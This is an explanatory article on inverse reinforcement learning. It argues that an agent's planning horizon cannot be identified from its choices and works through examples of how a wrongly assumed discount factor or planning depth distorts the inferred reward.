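# Planning horizon as a hidden variable in inverse reinforcement learning: how it biases inferred rewards

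## Reward, planning and horizon: what inverse reinforcement learning assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to its immediate worth to the agent, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL instead starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh to estimate the penalty, in seconds of driving, that the drivers attached to each kind of turn and road. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions that labour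 economists use the idea to study how workers choose between job offers, and that health economists use it to infer how physicians trade off risk and benefit when choosing treatments.

An agent's behaviour depends on both its reward function and the planner that turns rewards into choices. Suppose a driver turns into a street that is fast for three blocks and jammed after that. The driver may not much mind sitting in traffic, or may mind a great deal but have looked only three blocks ahead. The GPS trace is identical in both cases, so the analyst's estimate of how much the driver dislikes traffic depends on how far ahead the analyst assumes the driver looked.

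That distance is the planning horizon. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section on agent design, illustrates it by comparing dogs with people. A dog that runs to its owner when called is acting for a reward a little way off, but plausibly not for anything months away, whereas people work hard now to get a holiday next year.

### The basic model

IRL usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the present that affects what can happen next, and it picks an action a. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In the taxi study, a state was a road segment, an action was a turn at an intersection, and the road map fixed the transitions. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes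 action a in state s.

The reward r(s,a) is the immediate worth to the agent of taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying each one once per step of delay, so a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value V(s) is the discounted total the agent can expect from state s onward. The analyst knows the states, the actions and usually the transitions, observes a sample of the agent's choices, and tries to infer r.

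Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also include in their definition the number of steps T after which the task ends. T is a property of the task and doesn't record how far ahead the agent plans. A chess player may look three moves ahead in a game that lasts eighty. When Gleave and Toyer move from reinforcement learning to IRL, they treat the reward as unknown but still take γ and T as given.

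### Soft-optimal choice

An agent that planned perfectly would always take the most valuable action, and under that assumption a single slip in the data would rule out the agent's true reward function. Most current IRL therefore assumes soft-optimal choice, in which the agent takes better actions with exponentially higher probability. Three equations define it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

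log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values in state s. It is at least as high as the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most λ log n, where n is the number of actions. The temperature λ sets how random the agent's choices are. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, an agent with λ = 1 takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.1 it almost always takes the better one, and at λ = 10 it chooses almost at random.

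The logarithm of a sum in V is the maximum value of an optimisation problem. The agent chooses actions at random with probabilities q, and it picks q to maximise its expected Q plus λ times the entropy of q, which measures how evenly q spreads over the actions. Setting the derivative to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities add to one, makes q proportional to exp(Q/λ). Substituting that q into the objective gives λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), which is V.

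Econometricians reached the same formulas by a different route. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent maximises exactly instead of randomising, but its payoff from each action includes a random shock that it can see and the analyst cannot. The shocks are drawn from a skewed distribution called the Gumbel. Kang proves that the two models yield the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of data if the size of the shocks matches the temperature and their average is zero. The analyst therefore cannot use any record of states and actions to tell which kind of agent produced it, and theorems about one model also apply to the other.

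IRL runs these equations backwards, from choices to rewards. Choice frequencies give the analyst log π(a|s) − log π(b|s), which equals (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/λ. With λ fixed, the analyst can work out how much better one action is than another when the whole future is counted, but not the reward r. To get r from Q, the analyst has to subtract γE[V(s′)], the part of the action's value that comes from later steps, and this requires assuming a value γ̂ for γ. If γ̂ differs from γ, the analyst subtracts the wrong amount and the error ends up in the inferred reward. It can be proved that more data of the same kind does not, in general, identify γ.

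### The main forms of IRL, and what they take as given

Many reward functions fit any given behaviour even when γ is known, and the main forms of IRL differ largely in how they choose among them. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the choice as a linear program. It requires the observed action in every state to have at least as high a Q as every alternative. A reward of zero everywhere meets this requirement, so the program also maximises the gap in Q between the observed action and the next best, with a penalty on the total size of the rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL, the method used in the taxi study, makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. It then adjusts the reward until the predicted paths match the observed ones in their average features, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns. A later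 variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, conditions each choice only on what the agent could know at the time, and leads to the soft-optimal equations above. Adversarial IRL trains one neural network to act and another to distinguish its actions from the expert's. The second network's score contains a reward term, which the analyst keeps as the inferred reward.

In their standard forms, all of these methods take the horizon as given. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that researchers often use domain knowledge to choose the discount factor before learning the reward. Ziebart and colleagues approximated an infinite horizon with a large fixed one. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that standard IRL assumes a person sums reward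 over all future steps before each action. This assumption may do little harm for an experienced taxi driver, who can plausibly plan a whole trip across town, but it is much less plausible for someone choosing a pension.

### Three limits on foresight

"Horizon" is a loose word, and much of the trouble in this subject comes from using one number to stand for several different limits.

The most familiar way to represent a planning horizon is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35 per cent of its weight, and a reward thirty steps away keeps 4 per cent. The weight never reaches zero, so a large enough reward can always make up for the delay. Yao and colleagues treat the discount factor as the planning horizon. Their example comes from intensive care, where physicians differ in how quickly they wean patients off a ventilator.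 They take more aggressive weaning as a sign of a smaller discount factor, because it gives priority to immediate changes in the patient's state.

Planning depth works differently. An agent with depth h works out the next h steps, counting the one it is about to take, and keeps no explicit account of anything after them. In the barest version later rewards count for nothing at all. A more realistic version adds a rough estimate Ṽ of how good the position reached after h steps will be:

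Q_h(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹r_{h−1} + γʰ Ṽ(s_h)]

A chess player makes a similar rough estimate when judging a position "good for White" without playing it out. Kim and colleagues model people as using such estimates, learned separately for each depth, and show that cutting off the explicit sum is not equivalent to discounting. The weight on directly counted rewards drops to zero at h, whereas powers of γ never reach zero. A reward beyond the cut-off can therefore grow without limit and not affect the choice, unless the rough estimate reflects it.

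An agent with an inference budget has a fixed amount of computation, so how far ahead it can plan depends on both the budget and the environment. Suppose an agent can examine 100 positions. In a corridor without branches, it can look 100 steps ahead. If every position leads to two new ones, it can fully search only five steps ahead, because the first five steps contain 62 positions and the sixth would add another 64. If every position leads to three new ones, it can fully search only three steps ahead.

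*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the point with a maze containing a blue star and an orange star. The agent heads for the orange star when it is easy to find. When the walls make the search for it harder, the agent settles for the blue one, although the best path to the orange star has not become any longer. An agent with a fixed discount factor and no limit on search would choose the orange star in both cases.

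People's foresight probably varies in this way. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made planning shallower, people stopped searching a line of play once it showed a large loss, and planning depth changed with the demands of the task. A single number for a person's horizon is therefore at best an average, whichever of the three limits it describes.

### Noise, present bias and false beliefs

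Other things can make an agent look short-sighted, including random noise, which the soft-optimal model already represents with λ. But λ cannot account for every departure from good planning, because noise scatters choices around the best one, with worse mistakes less likely, while limited foresight pushes choices in the same direction every time. Jacob and colleagues note that a noise model makes the probability of an action depend on its true value and not on the effort needed to find that value. It therefore cannot explain why the agent in the maze switches stars when only the difficulty of the search has changed.

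*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* raises a related difficulty about a graduate student finishing a paper.

In that 2019 paper, the question is how an observer could tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. If the observer assumes that the student's errors are random, the observer has no reason to shift the estimate of the student's preferred finishing time in one direction rather than the other.

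Present bias is impatience that grows as a reward comes near. The usual model is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1+kt), where k sets the strength of the discounting. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the standard example of someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, the same person wants the $100. Evans and colleagues distinguish "naive" agents, who do not foresee such reversals, from "sophisticated" agents, who foresee them and will take a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid walking past a doughnut shop. When they asked 120 people to explain routes of both kinds, the highest-rated explanations were giving in to temptation and avoiding it, which suggests that people do not explain such choices only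 by taste or error.

The three weighting rules have different shapes. The figures below use γ = 0.9, a depth of six steps with no estimate of what lies beyond, and k = 1.

| Delay of the reward | Discount factor | Planning depth | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 step | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 steps | 0.59 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 steps | 0.35 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 30 steps | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |

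Only exponential discounting keeps an agent's plans consistent as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2024) take this result from earlier work and illustrate it with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits happen in successive steps, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. Going home is worth 0. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t), the full plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so a naive agent buys the membership. Once inside, it values exercising and then enjoying the benefits at −16 + 15 = −1, which is less than the value of going home, so it goes home.

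A depth limit also makes the agent inconsistent, but on the same numbers it stops the agent from starting a good plan, whereas present bias makes the agent abandon the plan when it is time to exercise. An agent that counts only two steps values buying the membership at −1 − 16 = −17, because the benefit of 30 comes on the third step, so it does not buy. If the same agent is already inside the gym with a free membership, it counts −16 + 30 = 14 and exercises.

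False beliefs also need to be distinguished from short planning horizons. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes the person knew this would conclude that they wanted a walk. The person's foresight was sound, since the plan was a good one for a world in which the café was open. An agent with a short planning depth, by contrast, may have accurate beliefs but not follow their consequences far enough ahead. That agent needs help with planning, whereas the café visitor needs correct information.

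### Two agents who take the near prize

Ada and Ben each stand at a junction and must choose between a prize worth 4, one step away, and a prize worth 10, five steps away. Both agents assign these same rewards to the prizes, and both take the nearer one.

Ada is patient, with γ = 0.99, but she plans only three steps, covering delays of 0, 1 and 2, and has no estimate of rewards after that. She therefore counts 3.96 for the near prize and nothing for the distant one, which she would have valued at about 9.5 had she seen it. Ben can plan as many steps ahead as he likes, but his γ is 0.7. He compares both prizes and takes the near one because it is worth 2.8 to him and the distant one only about 1.7.

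A single choice does not distinguish Ada from Ben, but changing the situation can. Ben switches to the distant prize once it is worth more than about 16.7, while Ada does not switch however large it is. A sign at the junction showing the way to the distant prize changes Ada's choice but not Ben's. Removing the side passages from the maze affects neither of them, because Ada can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the limit were instead on how much she could search in total, removing the passages could let her plan as far as the distant prize.

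Ben and a present-biased agent would choose differently if both prizes were ten steps further away and they had to commit now. Ben would still choose the near prize, because the extra delay shrinks the value of both prizes by the same factor. A hyperbolic discounter with weights 1/(1+t) also takes the near prize in the original set-up, by 2 to 1.7, but would take the distant one after the added delay, by 0.63 to 0.33. Ada cannot see what either agent would choose in the delayed case.

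These tests are easy to state because we know the prizes are worth 4 and 10. An analyst of real behaviour does not know the rewards and is trying to infer them.

### Capacity or preference

Ada's limit is one of capacity. Her rewards and her patience already rank the distant prize first, and her choice falls short by her own standard, which is why a sign is enough to change it. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, build an economic model around the same thought. Their agent does not discount the future at all. It estimates what a future event will be worth by simulating it mentally, and the simulation gets noisier the further off the event is. A Bayesian agent gives a noisy estimate less weight and leans more on its prior, the average worth of events of that kind. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the weight on the estimate is

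D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α is the noise variance added per period divided by the variance of the prior. When the prior mean is zero, the average perceived worth of an event is D(t) times its true worth. That is the hyperbolic formula again, from an agent with no impatience in it. With α = 0.1, an event ten periods away moves the agent half as much as the same event would today.

Gabaix and Laibson's agents reverse their preferences as time passes, but they do not want to commit themselves in advance, because their reversals come from poor forecasting, not weak self-control. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that discounting caused by poor forecasting has no normative weight. It would shrink with better information and disappear with full information. They cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount at 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but very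 little in a foraging task with analogous timing. The monkeys are unlikely to have cared more about their future in one task than in the other.

Ben is harder to correct. He has seen the distant prize, knows what it is worth, and would make the same choice however far in advance he had to make it. These are reasons to call his discount factor a preference, and to think that someone who wants to help him should respect it. But the economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures on a diminished scale. Gabaix and Laibson's formula gives this objection some support, because noise whose variance grew at the right geometric rate would reproduce Ben's exponential weights exactly. Ben might then be like Ada, except that he sees the future dimly where she doesn't see past a cut-off. His choice at the junction cannot rule this out, so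 his impatience is only arguably a preference. It would help to know whether he still takes the near prize after seeing the distant one more clearly.

The difference matters for AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalises a robot that must maximise a human's reward function without initially knowing it. Such a robot ought to show Ada the way to the distant prize, and probably ought to leave Ben alone. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong reward function is acceptable in a system built only to imitate, as long as the imitation works, but not in a system meant to learn someone's preferences. Accurate predictions are only weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes the person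 enjoys boring tasks will predict correctly on about 99 of the 100 days.

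## Why choices alone cannot separate the horizon from the reward

More data would not necessarily correct a system that takes a boring task for an enjoyable one. If the system may assign a different reward to each day of the project, it can fit day 100 as well, by concluding that the person enjoys the last step too. The general argument has three premises:

1. Unlimited observation of an agent in one environment reveals its policy π and the transition probabilities P, and nothing more.
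2. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any assumed discount factor γ̂ below 1, some reward function reproduces the policy exactly.
3. Nothing else in the data favours one γ̂ over another.

If all three hold, choices cannot identify γ, and they cannot identify the reward either, because the inferred reward depends on γ̂. The argument already assumes, in the analyst's favor, that the agent is soft-optimal, that its beliefs about the transitions are correct, and that the analyst knows the temperature λ, which only sets the unit of reward. Dropping any of these would add unknowns without adding data.

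### Building a reward for any discount factor

The second premise follows from the soft-optimal equations. Rearranging the equation for the policy gives

Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s)

and the equation for Q, with γ̂ in place of γ, gives r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ̂E[V(s′)]. Together they yield

r̂(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ̂E[V(s′)]

Normally V comes from the reward. Here the analyst can pick any bounded function V and any γ̂, and compute r̂ from them. It remains to check that V really is the value function of an agent with reward r̂ and discount factor γ̂. Substituting Q into the smoothed maximum gives

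λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = λ log [exp(V(s)/λ) Σₐ π(a|s)] = V(s)

because the probabilities in each state add up to one. For a given reward and a γ̂ below 1, the equations have only one bounded solution, so V is the value function and the agent's policy is exp((Q − V)/λ), which is π. Every action needs some probability because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The terms V(s) − γ̂E[V(s′)] add the value of the current state to the reward and subtract the expected discounted value of the next state. In the expected discounted sum of rewards, these terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect. Researchers call this potential shaping, and it leaves the reward ambiguous even when the analyst knows γ.

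With J states and K actions, the policy provides J(K − 1) independent numbers. The analyst wants to recover JK rewards and one discount factor, so there are J + 1 too few numbers. The free function V accounts for J of this shortfall and γ̂ for the remaining one. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) find the same shortfall in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* when they write out the full system of equations.

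In the extreme case, γ̂ = 0 and V = 0, which leaves r̂(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). The agent is then assumed to do no planning and to choose actions only because it likes them. Suppose a student revises on 90 per cent of evenings before an exam and goes out on the rest. This account ignores the exam and infers that the student enjoys revising more than going out, by λ log 9, or about 2.2λ.

The reward λ log π reproduces the policy for every discount factor γ̂, because setting V = 0 removes the term containing γ̂. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the log policy in this way as a "pseudo-reward". They treat γ as known because choices do not identify it without further assumptions or information.

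### Two restrictions that do not help

An obvious response is to allow fewer reward functions. IRL researchers often let the reward depend on the state but not on the action, which rules out λ log π in most cases. It does not pin down γ. Suppose the true reward is r(s), with discount factor γ above 0 and value function V. For any γ̂ between 0 and 1, the reward

r̂(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ̂ − 1)V(s)

produces the same policy. Its value function is (γ/γ̂)V, so γ̂ times the new continuation value equals γ times the old one. When all actions in a state bring the same immediate reward, the continuation value is the only thing that distinguishes them, so the choices do not change. This restriction excludes only γ̂ = 0, where the agent would have no reason to prefer any action and would choose evenly at random.

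Economists more often fix the reward of one reference action, such as buying nothing, at zero in every state. If a₀ is that action, V has to satisfy

V(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γ̂E[V(s′)|s,a₀]

For each γ̂ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. Fixing the discount factor therefore gives the analyst a single reward function, but every other discount factor below 1 also gives one.

### The econometric originals

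Econometricians proved this result in the 1990s and early 2000s for the dynamic discrete choice models that lead to the same equations. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) trace it to Lemma 3.3 of a 1994 handbook chapter by the economist John Rust and to Proposition 2 of *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002). Rust had stated that these models are not identified in general, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out the degree of underidentification.

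They consider an agent who chooses in two periods, and they fix three things: the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks to the agent's payoffs, and the payoffs of a reference action now and later. Exactly one set of current payoffs for the other actions then fits the data. If any of the three is fixed differently, another set of payoffs fits the same data equally well. They prove this by constructing the payoffs directly. Abbring and Daljord do the same for an infinite horizon, using the reference-action equation above.

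Magnac and Thesmar's list of assumptions also includes the distribution of the shocks. In IRL terms, the exponential form of soft-optimal choice is as much an assumption as γ̂ is. They add that the shortfall would be larger if the discount factor varied with the state, as it roughly does when people look further ahead in some situations than in others.

Knowing when a task ends is not enough to identify the discount factor γ from an agent's choices. On the last day there is no future left to plan for, so the agent's choices should directly reveal that day's rewards. But to learn anything about γ from the day before, the analyst has to assume that the rewards were the same on both days.

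Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with proving in 1993 that any dynamic model of this kind is observationally equivalent to a static one, which is the γ̂ = 0 case. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) credit the same paper with the broader point that data cannot identify the discount factor and an unrestricted payoff function together.

Abbring and Daljord conclude that a model with an assumed discount factor can fit any choice data if payoffs are unrestricted. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for that discount factor, or even for the claim that the agent plans. Hao and colleagues report that most studies fix the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it with the help of extra assumptions often find lower values.

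### When the whole planner is unknown

Fit cannot select γ̂, and simplicity may not be able to either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the planner and reward with the shortest combined description fails in a more general setting, where the planner can be any function from rewards to policies.

In that setting every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour. Watching the agent in more environments may not help, since an arbitrary planner can act differently in each. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much harm this ambiguity could do. Whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum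 possible.

To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then describe three pairs that explain the behaviour without capturing what anyone would call the agent's preferences:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else;
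- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the second pair's reward multiplied by −1.

A short program can build each of these planner-reward pairs from the policy. Any correct pair must also generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than they are. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a short program and adds almost nothing to the length, so an agent that pursues what it likes is about as simple as one that pursues what it hates. Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

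Their further claim, that the correct pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, has weaker support. They argue for it informally, citing how much detail a full account of human biases would need and people's disagreements about what is rational. The correct pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. But it would then be only slightly shorter than the degenerate pairs, and a change of programming language could make it longer than them.

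The ambiguity is smaller when the analyst knows that the agent is soft-optimal and only γ is unknown. This knowledge rules out two of the three degenerate pairs, because no discount factor makes a soft-optimal planner ignore its reward or seek the worst action. Choice frequencies also determine the differences in Q between actions, whatever γ̂ is. They don't determine how much of each difference comes from the action's immediate reward and how much from the value of the states it leads to.

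The greedy pair, with γ̂ = 0 and reward λ log π, remains a candidate, and Kolmogorov complexity still cannot rule it out. Given the transitions, a program can compute λ log π from the true reward and discount factor by solving the soft-optimal equations for π and taking the logarithm. The greedy pair's description is therefore only a few lines longer than the true pair's, even if a table of λ log π would be long.

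A cruder measure, the number of non-zero rewards, could do better. If the agent's true reward is zero everywhere except at an orange star, λ log π is non-zero in almost every state, so an analyst who prefers fewer non-zero entries will choose the star. But preferring sparse rewards assumes that agents care about only a few things, and it would give the wrong answer for someone who enjoys each day of a long project. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative" because observation alone cannot establish it.

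If γ is the only unknown in the planner, watching the same agent in a second environment may narrow it down, because a single number cannot account for every change in behaviour the way an arbitrary planner can.

### When the analyst knows the horizon

The proof so far concerns exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate allow the weight on a reward t steps away to be any function d(t) between 0 and 1 with d(0) = 1. These functions include hyperbolic discounting and "bounded planning", which is Ada's cut-off without her slight discounting.

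Such agents can change their minds as time passes, so Skalse and Abate define three soft-optimal versions: naive, sophisticated and "resolute". The resolute agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. In their gym example, it buys the membership and exercises. The sophisticated agent never buys the membership because it foresees that, once inside the gym, it would go home instead of exercising.

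Skalse and Abate then assume that the analyst knows the correct discount function. In that case, the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to one free number per state, the counterpart of V above. No simple formula gives the rewards that remain possible, but the analyst can compute them by working backwards from the end of the task. For resolute agents, exactly which rewards remain possible is still an open question.

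They also ask whether the inferred reward shows how the agent would act with a different discount function. The exponential case makes the difficulty visible. Adding c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward, for any function c, leaves the behaviour of an agent with discount factor γ unchanged. For an agent with discount factor γ′ the payments no longer cancel, and what remains is equivalent to an extra reward of

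(γ′ − γ)E[c(s′)]

This favours actions that lead to states with a high c. Any c fits the data equally well, so the analyst cannot tell how the agent would behave with γ′.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version for all three kinds of agent. If two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, the problem arises in every environment where the agent has some influence over the next state. If they differ only at longer delays, it arises in at least some environments. The first result applies when comparing an exponential discounter with a bounded planner who looks at least one step ahead, because their weights at one step are γ and 1. The second applies when comparing two such bounded planners with different depths.

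So even an analyst who knew that Ada counts exactly three steps could not, in general, work out from her choices what she would want if she could see further. A system trying to help her needs this information. The theorems apply only to tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights can add up to infinity in tasks that never end. Skalse and Abate leave for future work the case where the analyst assumes the wrong discount function.

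### Are equally good fits equally good?

If two reward functions reproduce the behaviour exactly, either will do for predicting the same agent in the same environment. Van der Laan and colleagues show that when γ is known, the pseudo-reward log π (with λ set to 1) also gives the correct difference in long-run value between any two policies in that environment, although it may look nothing like the agent's true reward. The free function V doesn't affect this comparison, but an unknown γ makes it unreliable, because the value of a policy whose rewards come late depends on how heavily the agent discounts.

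Two fits that both match every recorded turn can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. For example, the city might close the far end of the fast street that the driver turns into. Under the reward λ log π, the analyst would predict that the driver will keep turning in as often as before, because the value function is zero whatever the transitions are. But a driver who planned the whole trip and wanted to get home would stop turning in.

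Economists usually estimate these models to predict the effects of such changes. Magnac and Thesmar mention policies on education, retirement and fertility. Hao and colleagues cite work by Ching and Osborne in which allowing for greater impatience substantially changes the policy conclusions. Abbring and Daljord warn that even setting the reference action's reward to zero can alter such predictions, although no choice data could refute this assumption.

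### What a remedy has to deny

Recovering γ requires dropping at least one of the premises. Some methods drop the premise that the data cover only one policy in one environment. They use data on the same agent after the transitions change, on several agents who share a reward, or on how an agent deliberates as well as what it chooses.

Other researchers restrict which reward functions are allowed. An exclusion restriction requires a variable that affects the future but not the present reward, and Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 4 imposes a related condition on long-run values. Hao and colleagues instead restrict the shape of the reward, assuming only that the payoff rises with market profitability. They apply this to a group of fields in Story County, Iowa, where farmers planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time. They narrow these farmers' discount factor to between 0.681 and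 0.848, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. Experimenters who set the rewards themselves reduce the possible error even further.

A third group of methods uses information beyond the data to favour one γ̂, such as a prior belief about how far ahead people usually plan. Testing each γ̂ on held-out choices cannot replace such assumptions if rewards are unrestricted and the environment stays the same, because every γ̂ then predicts equally well once the data are unlimited. When one γ̂ predicts better in a finite sample, it does so because the data are limited or because the analyst restricted the rewards.

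## How a wrong horizon distorts one agent's inferred reward

Choices alone do not identify an agent's discount factor, so an analyst can assume a wrong value, γ̂, and see no sign of it in the data. The inferred reward is then wrong, and simple algebra gives the direction and size of the error.

### Two prizes at different distances

An agent chooses once between a near prize, worth 1 and one step away, and a far prize, worth 3 and four steps away. Its discount factor γ is 0.5 and its temperature λ is 0.25. The near prize has a discounted value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the far prize has one of 0.5⁴ × 3 = 0.1875. Dividing the difference, 0.3125, by λ gives 1.25, so the agent takes the near prize with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.25), or about 78 per cent.

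The analyst observes this percentage, knows λ, and knows that the near prize is worth 1. The only unknown is the worth of the far prize, r̂. The choice frequencies reveal the gap of 0.3125 whatever the analyst assumes about γ. With γ̂ = 0.95, the analyst therefore solves

0.95 − 0.95⁴ r̂ = 0.3125

and gets r̂ ≈ 0.78. The agent likes the far prize three times as much as the near one, and the analyst concludes that it likes the far prize less. Given the analyst's assumption, this is a sensible conclusion. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and a far prize worth 3 would take the near prize only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

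The mistake shows when the delays change so that both prizes are one step away. The analyst then predicts that the agent will take the prize that was nearer, worth 1, about 70 per cent of the time, but the agent takes the other one about 98 per cent of the time. A robot that used the inferred reward to decide which prize to fetch would bring the wrong one.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ̂. Every row reproduces the original 78 per cent exactly.

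| Assumed γ̂ | Inferred worth of the far prize | Predicted share taking the near prize when both are one step away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.54 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 3.42 | 2% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 3.00 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 1.61 | 15% |
| 0.85 | 1.03 | 47% |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 76% |

The inferred ranking of the two prizes reverses once γ̂ exceeds about 0.86, so every value in the usual range of 0.9 to 0.99 gives the wrong order for this agent. Underestimating γ slightly makes the far prize look better than it is, as expected. But at γ̂ = 0.3, the near prize, whose reward is fixed at 1, is worth only 0.3 in advance, which is less than the observed gap of 0.3125. The analyst can then explain the gap only by supposing that the agent wants to avoid the far prize.

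A mistake about planning depth can distort the inferred reward more than a mistake about discounting. Suppose Ada, who has a discount factor of 0.99 but plans only three steps, faces the same two prizes with the same λ. She values the near prize at 0.99 and the far one at 0. An analyst who knows her discount factor but assumes that she plans without limit solves 0.99 − 0.99⁴ r̂ = 0.99 and infers that the far prize is worth 0. The analyst would infer 0 even if the prize were worth 3,000. For the impatient agent, the inferred worth rises with the true worth, though only by about 0.08 per unit.

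### The general form of the bias

The same reasoning works in any environment. An analyst who keeps the same Q and V but assumes γ̂ subtracts γ̂E[V(s′)] from Q instead of γE[V(s′)]. The inferred reward is then

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)]

If the analyst overestimates the agent's foresight, γ − γ̂ is negative, and the formula lowers the inferred reward for actions that lead to valuable states. The agent did less to reach those states than a patient agent would have, and the analyst takes this as a dislike of those actions. If the analyst underestimates the agent's foresight, the formula raises the inferred reward for the same actions, and the analyst takes the agent's effort to reach a distant goal as enjoyment of the effort.

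The bias changes sign when the future consequence is bad. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 eats food that causes a stomach ache worth −5 at the next step. An analyst who assumes γ̂ = 0.95 adds (0.5 − 0.95) × (−5) = 2.25 to the inferred pleasure of eating it. Only differences between actions matter here, because adding the same amount to every action's reward changes no choice.

The size of the bias depends on both the error in γ̂ and the value of later states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we ignore the small bonus that V includes for randomness, V can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). For an agent with γ = 0.5, this is 2, so assuming 0.51 shifts any reward by at most 0.02. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, it is 100, so assuming 0.98, also an error of 0.01, can shift a reward by 1, which is the maximum reward.

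The formula holds only up to potential shaping, which for an agent with discount factor γ̂ moves reward earlier or later without changing any choice. The full set of rewards that fit the behaviour is therefore

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)] + Φ(s) − γ̂E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ is any bounded function of the state.

In the two-prize example with γ̂ = 0.95, setting Φ = 0 leaves both prizes at their true worth of 1 and 3 and puts the error on the steps before them. The inferred reward penalizes choosing the near prize by 0.45 and choosing the far one by 0.17. It also penalizes the three steps of waiting for the far prize by 0.34, 0.68 and 1.35. Discounted at 0.95, the penalties on the far route total about 2.26, five times the penalty on the near one.

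An analyst who allows rewards along the way can therefore conclude that the agent hates waiting, while one who allows rewards only at the prizes has to conclude that it does not much like the far prize. Shaping turns the first account into the second by moving the penalties into the prizes and adding 0.45 to both options, which brings the near prize back to 1 and leaves the far prize at 0.78.

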